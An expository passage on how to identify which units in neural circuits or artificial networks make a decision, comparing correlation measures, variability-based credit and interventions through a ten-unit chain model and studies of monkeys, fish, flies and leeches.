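# Which units in a network make its decision: correlation, variability and causal contribution compared

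## Making a decision and passing it on

In the study of brains and artificial networks, a decision maps many possible inputs to a few possible outcomes. A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right. A fish larva sees a small moving speck and either starts to hunt it or does not. A language model reads a long question and answers yes or no. *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* (Koulakov, Rinberg and Tsigankov) defines a decision as the evaluation of a function whose input is a stimulus that can vary along many dimensions and whose output is one of a few responses. The function may be stochastic, meaning that the same stimulus can lead to different responses on different occasions.

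A network that evaluates such a function consists of many units. A unit is any element that could be credited with the decision, such as a neuron, a whole brain area or a component of an artificial network. Once the network has reached a decision, an experimenter can read it from the activity of many units, but only some of them helped make it. Koulakov and colleagues give typing as an example. The activity of the finger muscles matches a typist's decisions perfectly, key by key, but the words are chosen elsewhere. An experimenter who looked for the units that best match the decision would therefore wrongly pick the muscles.

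Neuroscientists call a neuron sensory if its activity correlates with the stimulus and motor if it correlates with the response. In the task with the moving dots, the brain areas involved lie along a rough axis from sensory to motor. *How to find decision makers in neural networks* (2005), the published version of the same work, adds a third class, the neurons responsible for the decision. Below, a deciding unit is one that contributes to which outcome occurs, and a relay unit is one that passes on a decision, or the evidence for it, and adds nothing of its own. A motor unit can be either, because even a unit whose activity correlates perfectly with the response may have contributed something to it.

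Whether one unit can be called earlier than another also depends on the wiring. In a feedforward chain, the connections run one way, so no signal returns to a unit it has left, and any two units have a clear order. A recurrent network has at least one loop, so a unit's output can come back and change the same unit a moment later, and it may be impossible to say which unit comes first. Koulakov and colleagues point out that biological networks almost always contain loops.

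### The ten-unit chain

Noise, variance and gain are enough to describe a simple network that makes a decision. Noise is variation in activity that remains when the input stays the same. A unit's own noise is the part that originates in that unit rather than arriving from others. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the size of the noise. A unit that is 1 above its mean on half the trials and 1 below on the other half has a variance of 1. When independent noises add up, so do their variances. Gain is the factor by which a change in a unit is multiplied on its way to the output. If one connection on the route triples the signal and the others pass it on unchanged, the gain is 3. Noise that travels this route arrives with 9 times its original variance, because variance scales with the square of the gain. A negative gain means that a rise in the unit's activity lowers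 the output.

The standard example in the sections that follow is a row of ten units, a case of a model that Koulakov and colleagues call the "nematode" network for its resemblance to a simple worm. Each unit's activity is the activity of the previous unit plus its own noise:

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + \eta_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10, \qquad x_0 = 0$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $\eta_i$ is its own noise. Every $\eta_i$ has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance, and the noises are independent of one another. Setting $x_0$ to zero means that the chain receives no input. The decision is the sign of the last unit: outcome 1 if $x_{10}$ is positive, outcome 0 if it is negative. Every gain is 1, and the last activity is therefore a plain sum:

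$$x_{10} = \eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_{10}$$

One trial might run as follows.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own noise | +0.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Activity | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The tenth unit ends at 0.8, so the outcome is 1. Without the noise of unit 7, the sum would have been −0.3 and the outcome 0. Removing only the noise of unit 4 would have left −0.1, which also gives 0. Without the noise of unit 2, the outcome would still have been 1. On the next trial the ten numbers are different, and the noise of other units determines the outcome. Over many trials no unit has more influence than another, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms and all the terms are equally large on average. Koulakov and colleagues conclude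 that all the units contribute equally, which in a chain of ten means a tenth each.

Correlation with the decision gives a very different ranking. The sign of the tenth unit agrees with the outcome on every trial, by definition. The sign of the first unit agrees on only about 60% of trials, although its contribution is just as large. An eleventh unit that copied the tenth without noise would also agree on every trial but would contribute nothing to the decision, like the finger muscle in the typing example.

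### Why the stimulus stays the same

The chain has no input. Suppose instead that $x_0$ is 20 and that each unit's noise has a variance of 1. The last unit then has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so it practically never falls below zero. All ten units are positive and match the outcome on trial after trial, and nothing in the recordings distinguishes them. Koulakov and colleagues argue that the units are then all relays, and that the outside world makes the decision by supplying the input. They therefore look for deciding units only where the input is weak compared with the noise. That is partly a choice about what to call deciding. A network that turns strong motion into the correct eye movement has also done some work, but comparing trials that all end the same way cannot show which units did it.

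A second reason for holding the stimulus constant, which applies however one defines a deciding unit, is that a neuron's activity can match an animal's choices merely because the stimulus drives both. If a monkey judges leftward and rightward motion correctly on 90 percent of trials, a neuron that tracks the direction of the dots without error will match the monkey's choice on 90 percent of trials, even if no signal from it ever reaches the circuits that choose. Showing the same dots on every trial removes this match. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, therefore reserve the term "choice-related signal" for activity that carries information about the choice beyond what it carries about the stimulus. Many experimenters use a single uninformative stimulus, such as dots with no overall direction.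 The animal must still answer, and its answers vary.

Some neurons in V5/MT, a area of the monkey's visual cortex that responds to motion, pass this test. *Interneuronal correlations at longer time scales predict decision signals* describes how their activity varies with the animal's report from trial to trial even when the stimulus is fixed. The neuron's variation may have influenced the choice, or the choice, once under way, may have sent signals back to the neuron. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, warn that researchers often interpret such correlations as causal when they may reflect these top-down signals.

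### Observing and intervening

Researchers can observe a unit by recording its activity while the network runs undisturbed, or intervene by changing that activity and seeing how the outcome is affected. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* treats decision-related firing as circumstantial evidence, enough to make a neuron a candidate, and proposes testing the neuron directly by activating it and seeing whether the choices change.

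The two approaches can give very different results, and the difference is easy to measure in artificial networks. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) ran both kinds of test on Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from different stages of training, using six model sizes and eight stages. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, recovered the variable of interest almost perfectly at every size from the earliest stage on. Xun then pushed the activity along the direction the probe had used. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, this shifted the model's answer no more than equally large pushes in random directions did. Xun tested only the simplest edit, along one direction at one place in the network, and a more elaborate one might have worked. Still, the result shows that a probe can read a variable from a direction that affects the answer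 no more than a random one, so its effect has to be tested separately.

### Command neurons

Biologists had tried to identify decisive cells by intervention long before this. By the 1970s, researchers on crayfish, molluscs and other invertebrates were using the term "command neuron" for a cell that evokes some behaviour when an experimenter stimulates it. In *The command neuron concept*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1978) objected that this usage ignored what the cell does in the animal's normal life. Their doubts came from a giant cell in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which they describe in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). The cell seemed an ideal candidate because it connected to a great many other neurons and even sent branches to the muscles. Other researchers were calling it a command neuron, but stimulating it never evoked any behaviour and only adjusted activity that was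 already going on.

Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be necessary and sufficient for initiating a given behaviour, and they set out three tests. The experimenter first records the neuron while the animal receives the stimulus and performs the behaviour, to establish when and how it fires. The experimenter then removes the neuron, after which the stimulus should no longer produce the response. Finally, the experimenter fires the neuron in its normal pattern, which should produce the complete behaviour. The pattern must be normal because a neuron driven far harder than it ever fires by itself may have effects that it never has in life.

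Few neurons have met all three criteria, usually because they fail the test of necessity. Nervous systems have redundancy, so other units can do the work of one that is lost. Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019), in *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, studied a small group of cells in the brains of zebrafish larvae that become active as the fish begins to hunt. Activating a single one of these cells with light could set off a whole hunting sequence with no prey present, but only in about 20 percent of trials and after an average delay of about 4 seconds. Activating the whole group triggered hunting reliably within about 80 milliseconds. Destroying the group with a laser impaired hunting but did not abolish it. About a tenth of the labelled cells survived the laser, and since one cell can sometimes start a hunt, these may have been enough to sustain the hunting that remained.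 No single cell in this group is a command neuron. Kupfermann and Weiss had foreseen such cases and suggested the term "command system" for a group that passes the tests as a whole although its members fail them individually.

Even when activating a neuron is sufficient to produce a behaviour, the neuron may depend on others that it recruits. In fruit flies, activating as few as two neurons of the right type can produce forward walking or grooming. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024), in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, found that these "command-like" neurons recruit many others among the roughly 1,300 that run from the fly's brain to its motor centres. Those for forward walking connect directly to 32 such cells and those for backward walking to 14. The team then removed the flies' heads, so that they could still stimulate the axons of the command-like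 neurons, but those neurons could no longer recruit the others. Stimulation still produced backward walking, but not forward walking or grooming. For those two behaviours, the command-like neurons had been sufficient only together with the neurons they recruited.

The best vertebrate candidate is the Mauthner neuron, one of a pair of very large cells in the fish hindbrain. A single impulse from it bends the body into a C and starts an escape. For decades it seemed to fail the test of necessity, because fish without it still made some fast escapes. *The archerfish predictive C-start* (Schuster, 2023) describes later experiments in which Hecker and colleagues destroyed one Mauthner neuron in zebrafish larvae and waited until its long axon had also degenerated. The larvae lost all their fast, powerful starts towards one side, and still lacked them as adults. A neuron can therefore seem unnecessary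 because it was not completely removed.

But a neuron can pass the tests without being where the decision forms. Archerfish turn towards falling prey within a few hundredths of a second, and Schuster expects the Mauthner neuron to give only the final "go", after other circuits have worked out where the prey will land. The ten-unit chain has the same problem. If the fifth unit is held at zero on every trial, the noise of the later units still produces outcomes 0 and 1 equally often, so the fifth unit is not necessary. If it is held at +2 (with a noise variance of 1 per unit), outcome 1 follows on only about 81 percent of trials, so it is not sufficient either. Only the tenth unit and any noiseless copies placed after it pass. If we use these criteria to search for deciding units, we end up back at the finger muscles, and we exclude any unit that contributes a tenth of the decision.

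Later measures assign units degrees of credit for a decision, and fall into three families. Measures of correlation, such as choice probability and mutual information, quantify how closely a unit's activity matches the decision over repeated trials, or locate where in the network the match first appears. Measures of variability trace differences between trials to the units where they originate, and credit each unit with the part of its variability that reaches the output. Measures of intervention record how the outcome changes when an experimenter silences a unit, stimulates it, or replaces its activity.

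## Correlation with the decision

The more accurately an observer can guess the outcomes of many trials from one unit's activity alone, the more closely that unit correlates with the decision. The usual measures of this correlation all give the last unit of the ten-unit chain the highest score. Where units share noise or receive feedback, a unit that contributes nothing to the decision can also score well.

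### Mutual information, choice probability and probes

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a unit's activity reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. If one of two outcomes has probability $p$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 when the outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The mutual information between a unit's activity $x$ and the decision $d$ is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains once $x$ is known:

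$$I(x;d) = h\big(P(d=1)\big) - \mathrm{E}_x\big[h\big(P(d=1\mid x)\big)\big]$$

If a unit has two equally common states, and outcome 1 follows the first state on 90 percent of trials and the second on 10 percent, then the two outcomes are equally likely overall and the decision has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the unit's state reduces that to 0.47 bits, so the unit carries 0.53 bits of information about the decision. No unit can carry more than one bit about a decision with two outcomes.

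Choice probability is the probability that a unit was more active on a randomly drawn trial that ended in outcome 1 than on one that ended in outcome 0, where both trials had the same stimulus. For example, a neuron might fire 9, 12 and 15 impulses before three leftward choices, and 8, 10 and 11 before three rightward ones. The leftward trial has more impulses in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the choice probability for leftward choices is 0.78. A value below 0.5 would mean that the neuron fires less before leftward choices than before rightward ones.

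Real values are usually much closer to chance. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* gives 0.55 as a typical average and 0.67 to 0.75 as the high end. Such small departures from chance take many trials to detect. Chicharro and colleagues approximate the standard error for $K$ trials as $1/\sqrt{12Kp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of trials with one of the two choices. If the choices are evenly split, 30 trials give a standard error of about 0.11, and it takes more than 500 trials to put a value of 0.55 two standard errors above chance.

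Mutual information can detect relationships that choice probability misses. For example, a unit's activity might be 0 whenever the outcome is 0, and either +2 or −2, equally often, whenever the outcome is 1. The activity determines the outcome completely, so the mutual information is one bit. But the choice probability is 0.5, because the outcome-1 trial has the higher activity in half of the pairs.

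A linear probe multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one of two outcomes depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The experimenter fits the weights on some trials and can test the predictions on others. A unit can get a large weight because it improves the predictions, even if it did not contribute to the decision. For example, suppose that the decision is the sign of some signal $v$, that one recorded unit carries $v$ plus noise, and that a second carries the same noise alone. The probe can subtract the second unit from the first to recover $v$ and predict every decision. The second unit then gets a weight as large as the first, although its activity is unrelated to the decision and would predict it only at chance by itself.

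### Correlation along the chain

In the ten-unit chain, the activity of unit $n$ is the sum of the first $n$ noises, and the final activity contains those same noises plus the remaining ones. If each noise has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two activities is $n$ and their variances are $n$ and 10. Their correlation is therefore

$$\rho_n = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n \cdot 10}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{10}}$$

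Two zero-mean Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho$. This formula gives the third column of the table. The other measures follow from the same correlation.

| Unit | Correlation with final activity | Trials on which its sign matches the decision | Choice probability | Mutual information (bits) | Share of the final variance it adds |
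|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.05 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1/10 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1/10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1/10 |

Unit 10 has about twenty times as much mutual information with the decision as unit 1, although both add the same amount of noise to the sum. Each unit's activity includes everything added by the units before it, so mutual information rises along the chain whether or not the later units contribute more. With enough trials, a probe puts all its weight on unit 10, because the other nine units add nothing to the prediction once unit 10's activity is known. If the experimenter records only units 1 to 9, the probe puts all its weight on unit 9.

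A strong input removes even these differences, as in the earlier example with an input of 20. If the input is instead +20 on half the trials and −20 on the other half, again with a noise variance of 1 per unit, every unit carries almost exactly one bit, as Koulakov and colleagues point out for chains with a high signal-to-noise ratio. With +20 on every trial, no unit could carry any information, because the outcome would be certain. An input of ±5 already reduces the differences between units considerably, since even unit 1 then matches the decision on 94 percent of trials.

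### Shared noise

In the chain, a high score at least means that a unit lies on the path to the output. This need not be true when units lie side by side. The standard model of a perceptual decision has a population of sensory neurons and a readout that adds up their activities with different weights:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_N r_N$$

Here $r_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $w_i$ is its readout weight, and the choice depends on whether $R$ exceeds a threshold. For this model, Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the relation between choice probabilities, weights and shared noise. If the activities are Gaussian and the two choices are equally frequent, it is

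$$\mathrm{CP}_i = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\xi_i}{\sqrt{2-\xi_i^2}}\right), \qquad \xi_i = \frac{\sum_j C_{ij}w_j}{\sqrt{C_{ii}}\;\sigma_R}$$

where $\xi_i$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and the readout, $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, $C_{ii}$ is the variance of neuron $i$, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the readout. For small correlations, the choice probability is about $0.5 + 0.45\,\xi_i$. The neuron's own weight is only one term in the sum that determines $\xi_i$. The others come from every neuron with which it shares noise.

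A neuron with no weight can therefore have a choice probability above chance. Suppose neurons A and B receive the same noise, with variance 1, and each adds independent private noise, also with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5. If the choice is the sign of A alone, B has no influence on it, but B's choice probability is still 0.73. *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* (Wohrer and Machens, 2013) also describes how an unused neuron can show choice-related activity because it correlates with one that the animal uses.

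A neuron that contributes nothing to the decision can have a higher choice probability than the neurons that determine it. If the readout adds up four neurons like A, each with the common noise and its own private noise, each of the four has a choice probability of 0.88. A fifth neuron that carries only the common noise and has no output connections has a choice probability of 0.94. This is higher because adding up the four neurons partly cancels their private noise but not the common noise.

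A neuron can also influence the choice without correlating with it. Suppose the readout is the sum of two neurons' activities, which have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1. When the first neuron's activity rises, the second's falls by the same amount on average, so the first neuron's correlation with the readout is zero and its choice probability is 0.5. Yet raising the first neuron's activity by 1 while leaving the second alone would increase the frequency of outcome 1 from 50 to about 72 percent. The example is artificial, but an experimenter who considers only neurons that correlate with the choice can miss one like this.

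Shared noise also makes it hard to judge how much a typical neuron contributes. If a readout adds up independent neurons with equal weights, a choice probability of 0.55 implies a pool of about 81 neurons, each supplying about 1 percent of the readout's variance. But a pool of a million neurons can produce the same choice probability if the average correlation between pairs is only 0.012, and silencing any one of them would have no detectable effect.

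In principle, an experimenter who knows all the covariances can remove the effect of shared noise by solving for the weights. For A and B, the covariances with the readout are 2 and 1, the variance of each neuron is 2, and the covariance between them is 1. The only weights that fit are 1 for A and 0 for B, which is correct. But the calculation requires the covariances of all the neurons that matter, and experimenters record only a small sample of those neurons. Wohrer and Machens propose using averages over many such samples to estimate how many neurons an animal uses, and over what period, rather than the weight of each one.

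Even knowing the covariances exactly would not solve the problem of the chain. Applied to the ten units, the same calculation gives unit 10 a weight of 1 and the other nine a weight of 0. These weights correctly show which unit feeds directly into the final threshold, but not that nine tenths of the variance in unit 10 came from earlier units.

Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, examined how much of a real pattern of choice probabilities comes from shared noise and how much from readout weights. In a first simulation, they divided 1,000 neurons into two equal pools and let only the first affect the choice. The second pool's choice probabilities still differed from chance as long as it shared noise with the first. Without this shared noise, they fell to chance and rose again only when the second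 pool had some weight in the decision.

Gu and colleagues then turned to MSTd, an area of monkey cortex where many neurons respond to the direction of the animal's own movement. Some of these neurons prefer one direction when the monkey sees the scene move and the opposite direction when its balance organs sense the motion. Earlier recordings had shown that these "opposite" cells tend to have choice probabilities above 0.5 when the monkey relies on its sense of balance and below 0.5 when it relies on vision. Shared noise alone could reproduce this pattern, and so could a readout that interpreted each cell according to its preferred direction in the balance task. The readout explanation fitted the other neural and behavioural data substantially better. They conclude that choice probabilities reflect readout weights, but that in large populations this is visible only when neurons share noise.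 Choice probabilities are therefore useful for comparing detailed models of a population, but a single neuron's choice probability does not measure its readout weight.

A neuron's choice probability also depends on how often the animal makes each choice. Haefner (2015), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities in the presence of choice bias*, calculated that it moves further from 0.5 as the choices become less evenly split, even if the neuron's correlation with the readout stays the same. When 90 percent of choices go one way, the distance from 0.5 is about 22 percent larger. Chicharro and colleagues looked for this effect in classic recordings from the motion area MT and found it in neurons with choice probabilities above 0.5. The increase was larger than Haefner's calculation predicts and was not symmetrical, which they attribute partly to fluctuations in the neurons' responsiveness.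 Choice probabilities can therefore differ between neurons recorded with different stimuli, or from animals with different biases, for reasons unrelated to the neurons' roles in the decision.

### Feedback from a choice already made

The formula for choice probability depends only on the correlation between a neuron and the variable that determines the choice. Chicharro and colleagues show that the formula holds whether the neuron influences that variable, receives feedback from it, or both. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, add that a common input may affect both the neuron and the choice. The same choice probability is compatible with all of these arrangements.

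A unit in a loop can influence the choice early in a trial and merely reflect it later. Suppose a sensory unit has independent noise of variance 1 in the early and late parts of a trial, and the decision is the sign of the sum of its early activity and noise of variance 9 from elsewhere. The early activity supplies a tenth of the sum's variance, as unit 1 does in the chain, and has the same choice probability of 0.64. After the decision, feedback shifts the unit's late activity by 0.26, up if the outcome is 1 and down if it is 0. The late activity then also has a choice probability of 0.64, although it came too late to affect the decision. If the feedback were 1 instead of 0.26, the late choice probability would be 0.92, and the late activity would look far more important than the early activity that influenced the decision.

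Evidence for feedback of this kind comes from V2, an early visual area in the monkey brain. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, recorded from 76 depth-sensitive neurons while two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots lay nearer or farther than its surroundings. The apparent depth of the patch changed at random with every video frame for two seconds. They compared the frames that came before "near" and "far" choices to work out how strongly each moment of the stimulus affected the decision.

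Choice probability levelled off after about half a second and stayed there, even though the monkeys relied mostly on the beginning of the stimulus and less and less on what followed. If choice probability reflected only the influence of neuronal noise on the decision, it should have declined over the trial too. Choice probabilities were also lower when the monkeys could earn a large reward, even though they made more use of the stimulus on those trials and noise in the neurons that represent it should therefore have had more influence on their choices.

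Nienborg and Cumming also found that the neurons responded about 16 percent more strongly to the same depths on trials that ended in the neurons' preferred choice. Attention changes the responses of sensory neurons in a similar way, so the researchers suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, reflecting an expectation or a decision already under way, alter activity in V2. They acknowledge that a sufficiently elaborate pattern of shared noise might explain the results without feedback. Even then, the choice signals of some neurons would come from other neurons rather than from any influence of their own on the decision.

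These findings do not rule out a real feedforward effect early in the trial. Feedback cannot reflect a choice before the choice has begun to form, and the monkeys relied most on the early part of the stimulus. A steady choice probability could then have an early component from noise that influences the decision and a late component from feedback, as in the worked example. Chicharro and colleagues cite a hierarchical network model of area MT by Wimmer and colleagues (2015) as theoretical work that gives feedback an important role in perceptual decisions.

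Slow noise could produce a nearly steady signal without any feedback. If the sensory unit in the example received no feedback, but its late activity had a correlation of 0.8 with its early activity, its late choice probability would still be 0.61. The late activity would be correlated with the choice only because it resembled the early activity, which had influenced the choice. Timing alone therefore does not prove feedback. An early signal also does not prove that the neurons influenced the choice, because a monkey may begin a trial leaning towards one answer. If that bias also reaches its sensory neurons, their activity will be correlated with the choice from the start.

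Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, tested the feedforward explanation by changing when monkeys used the evidence. The monkeys watched seven short pulses of motion. The early pulses were more informative in some sessions and the late pulses in others, and the monkeys learned to weight them accordingly. The researchers fitted linear probes to groups of MT neurons recorded together and tracked how well the combined activity matched the choice over time. In every version of the task, the choice signal came later than the part of the stimulus that had most influenced the decision. A further choice signal appeared after the stimulus ended.

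Levi and colleagues conclude that noise passing forward from MT is not a major source of MT's choice signals. Their result considerably weakens the feedforward view for this area and task, although a larger late signal could hide a small early feedforward contribution. MT is still relevant to the decision, since altering its activity changes how monkeys judge motion. An area can supply the evidence for a choice even when most of its correlation with that choice comes from feedback.

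### How widespread choice signals are

Researchers have often ranked brain areas by average choice probability and treated the highest-ranked as central to the decision. In monkeys judging the direction of moving dots, choice probability averaged 0.54 in MT neurons and 0.70 in neurons in LIP, which is further along the visual pathway, yet silencing LIP did not measurably impair the decisions. A chain of units would produce the same ranking even if its later units contributed nothing to the decision.

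Choice signals in the same area can also vary between animals and tasks. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and from V2 while two monkeys judged whether an image looked more like natural texture or noise. When the image was ambiguous, neurons in both areas predicted one monkey's choices, but neurons in neither area predicted the other's. The same two animals had shown a different pattern in an earlier task, and the neurons more sensitive to the stimulus were not reliably the ones that matched the choice. Ziemba and colleagues think these signals are unlikely to directly reflect the formation of the decision.

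When an animal reports its decision by moving, activity related to the movement also correlates with the decision, and such activity can be almost everywhere. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) trained mice to compare the contrast of images and answer by turning a wheel. They found signals related to the stimulus in visual and frontal areas, and signals related to movement across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Activity in almost any part of that surface could therefore have helped predict the mouse's answer, but only silencing the visual and frontal areas biased its choices.

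## The first unit to correlate with the decision

The last unit of the ten-unit chain correlates best with the decision because its activity contains the noise of every unit before it. Subtracting the correlation it inherits from unit 9 leaves the part that arose at unit 10. Koulakov and colleagues base their first definition of a deciding unit on this difference. They start from the simpler idea that the decision maker is the first unit on the way from sensory input to motor output whose activity correlates significantly with the response. Taking differences turns this idea into a measure that can divide credit among several units.

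### Credit for the rise in correlation

The emergence measure gives unit $i$ the credit

$$c_i = F(I_i) - F(I_{i-1}), \qquad F(I_0) = 0$$

where $I_i$ is the mutual information between the unit's activity and the decision, and $F$ is a function that converts bits to a scale from 0 to 1. In a chain with Gaussian noise and no input, $F(I_i)$ equals the squared correlation between unit $i$ and the final activity, before the threshold reduces that activity to an outcome.

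The derivation splits the final activity into two parts:

$$x_N = g_i x_i + \xi_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain from unit $i$ to the end of the chain, and $\xi_i$ is all the noise that later units add, each multiplied by its own gain. Because $\xi_i$ is independent of $x_i$, the variances of the two parts add up to the final variance. The fraction that comes through unit $i$ is

$$\rho_i^2 = \frac{g_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_N)}$$

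The correlation $\rho_i$ also determines the mutual information, since a unit that correlates more strongly with the final activity always carries more information about that activity's sign. $F$ inverts this relationship and gives the square of the correlation that would produce the observed mutual information. For example, unit 5 of the ten-unit chain carries 0.28 bits, and $F(0.28)$ is 0.5. An experimenter therefore needs to record only the outcomes and one unit at a time.

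Using mutual information without $F$ gives the wrong credits in the ten-unit chain, although Koulakov and colleagues consider $F$ close enough to a straight line for this to work in practice. Units 1 and 10 contribute equally, but rises in mutual information would give unit 1 a credit of 0.05 and unit 10 a credit of 0.33. Rises in the plain correlation err the other way, with 0.32 for unit 1 and 0.05 for unit 10. The squared correlation rises by the same amount at every unit, because the variances of independent noises add up, unlike their standard deviations.

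The table gives $F$ along three versions of the chain. In one, only unit 4 has noise. In another, all ten units have equal noise. The last also has equal noise, but the link from unit 5 to unit 6 triples the signal.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unit 4 noisy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal noise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
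| Equal noise, link after unit 5 tripled | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When only unit 4 is noisy, the units before it never vary and the units after it copy its activity. $F$ therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at unit 4, which gets all the credit for the decision. Koulakov and colleagues point out that the threshold at the end of the chain gets none. The threshold is the only nonlinear element in the network, but it just converts an activity whose sign unit 4 has already determined. By this definition, a unit that only adds its own variation to a signal can be the sole decision maker.

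With equal noise, $F$ rises by 0.1 at each step, and every unit gets 10 percent.

If the link after unit 5 triples the signal, it multiplies the variance of the noise from the first five units by nine. If each unit's noise has a variance of 1, the final variance is 5 × 9 + 5 = 50. Each of units 1 to 5 gets 9/50 of the credit, or 18 percent, and each of units 6 to 10 gets 1/50, or 2 percent. Units 1 to 5 behave exactly as before, but their correlation with the decision has risen because a later connection changed. Unit 5 now carries 0.67 bits instead of 0.28. A link that multiplied the signal by −3 would produce the same credits, because squaring removes the sign. Koulakov and colleagues prove that in any chain of this kind, a unit's credit equals the fraction of the final variance that originates in it.

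### Trees and loops

The measure also works when several chains merge before the output, as long as each unit sends its signal to only one other unit. In such a tree, a unit's credit is its own $F$ minus the $F$ of every unit that feeds directly into it. Suppose units A and B both feed the output unit, C, and all three have noise of variance 1. A and B each have an $F$ of 1/3 and C has an $F$ of 1, so C's credit is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. For signals that take time to travel, Koulakov and colleagues propose adding up a unit's correlations over all the moments before the decision.

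They leave open whether the formula works for anything other than trees. It can fail in a feedforward network when a path splits and rejoins. For example, let A and B be noiseless copies of a unit U, and let C add them together. If U and C each have noise of variance 1, the final activity contains U's noise twice and has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. U, A and B all have an $F$ of 0.8. The formula subtracts U's contribution twice, once through A and once through B, so C's credit is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, although C supplies a fifth of the variance.

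The first step of the derivation assumes that a unit's activity is independent of the noise added after it. This assumption fails in a loop, because once a signal has gone round, the unit's activity contains noise that later units added on the previous circuit. The order of the units is also arbitrary. Suppose A sends its activity to B and B sends its own back to A. The signal goes round twice, each unit adds fresh noise of variance 1 on each circuit, and the decision is the sign of B's final activity. That activity is the sum of four noises, two from each unit, so A and B contribute half each. On the last circuit, A's activity contains three of the four noises and B's contains all of them. If A counts as the earlier unit, it gets 3/4 of the credit and B gets 1/4. If the count starts with B on the first circuit and goes on to A, B gets 1/2 and A gets 1/4.

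An experimenter who could separate the circuits could treat this loop as a chain of four steps and give each step a quarter, so each unit would correctly get half. But neurons in a real loop are active continuously, and many loops overlap, so there are no separate steps.

### Side branches and missing units

Suppose an eleventh unit, S, copies unit 5 of the ten-unit chain without noise and sends nothing onward. S matches the decision as well and as early as unit 5 does, but cannot affect it. If the experimenter knows the wiring, subtraction gives S the correct credit of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the experimenter has recorded S but not unit 5, S takes unit 5's place in the sequence and gets unit 5's 10 percent of the credit. If unit 5 was also the only noisy unit in the chain, S gets all the credit.

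Knowing the wiring does not always help either. If S adds its own noise with a variance of 5, its $F$ falls to 0.25 and its credit to −0.25. The derivation assumes that every unit lies on a path to the output, which is often what the experimenter wants to find out.

Leaving units out of the recording distorts the credit assigned even to units on the path. If the experimenter records only units 1, 5 and 10 of the ten-unit chain, those units are assigned 10, 40 and 50 percent of the credit, because each is also assigned the credit of any unrecorded units just before it.

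The simpler rule, which looks for the first unit with a significant correlation, also depends on the number of trials. With 30 trials split evenly between the outcomes, unit 3, with a choice probability of 0.75, is the first we should expect to differ from chance by two standard errors. With about 65 trials, unit 1 would too. Running more trials would alone make the decision seem to occur two units further upstream.

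### Swimming and crawling in the leech

In *Optical Imaging of Neuronal Populations During Decision-Making*, Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan (2005) searched for the first neurons to reflect a decision and then tested whether those neurons influenced it. A leech may respond to the same disturbance by swimming or by crawling. The researchers worked with the isolated nerve cord, which still produces the motor commands for both behaviours. They gave it identical electric shocks and recorded from the motor nerves, which sometimes carried the swimming pattern and sometimes the crawling pattern.

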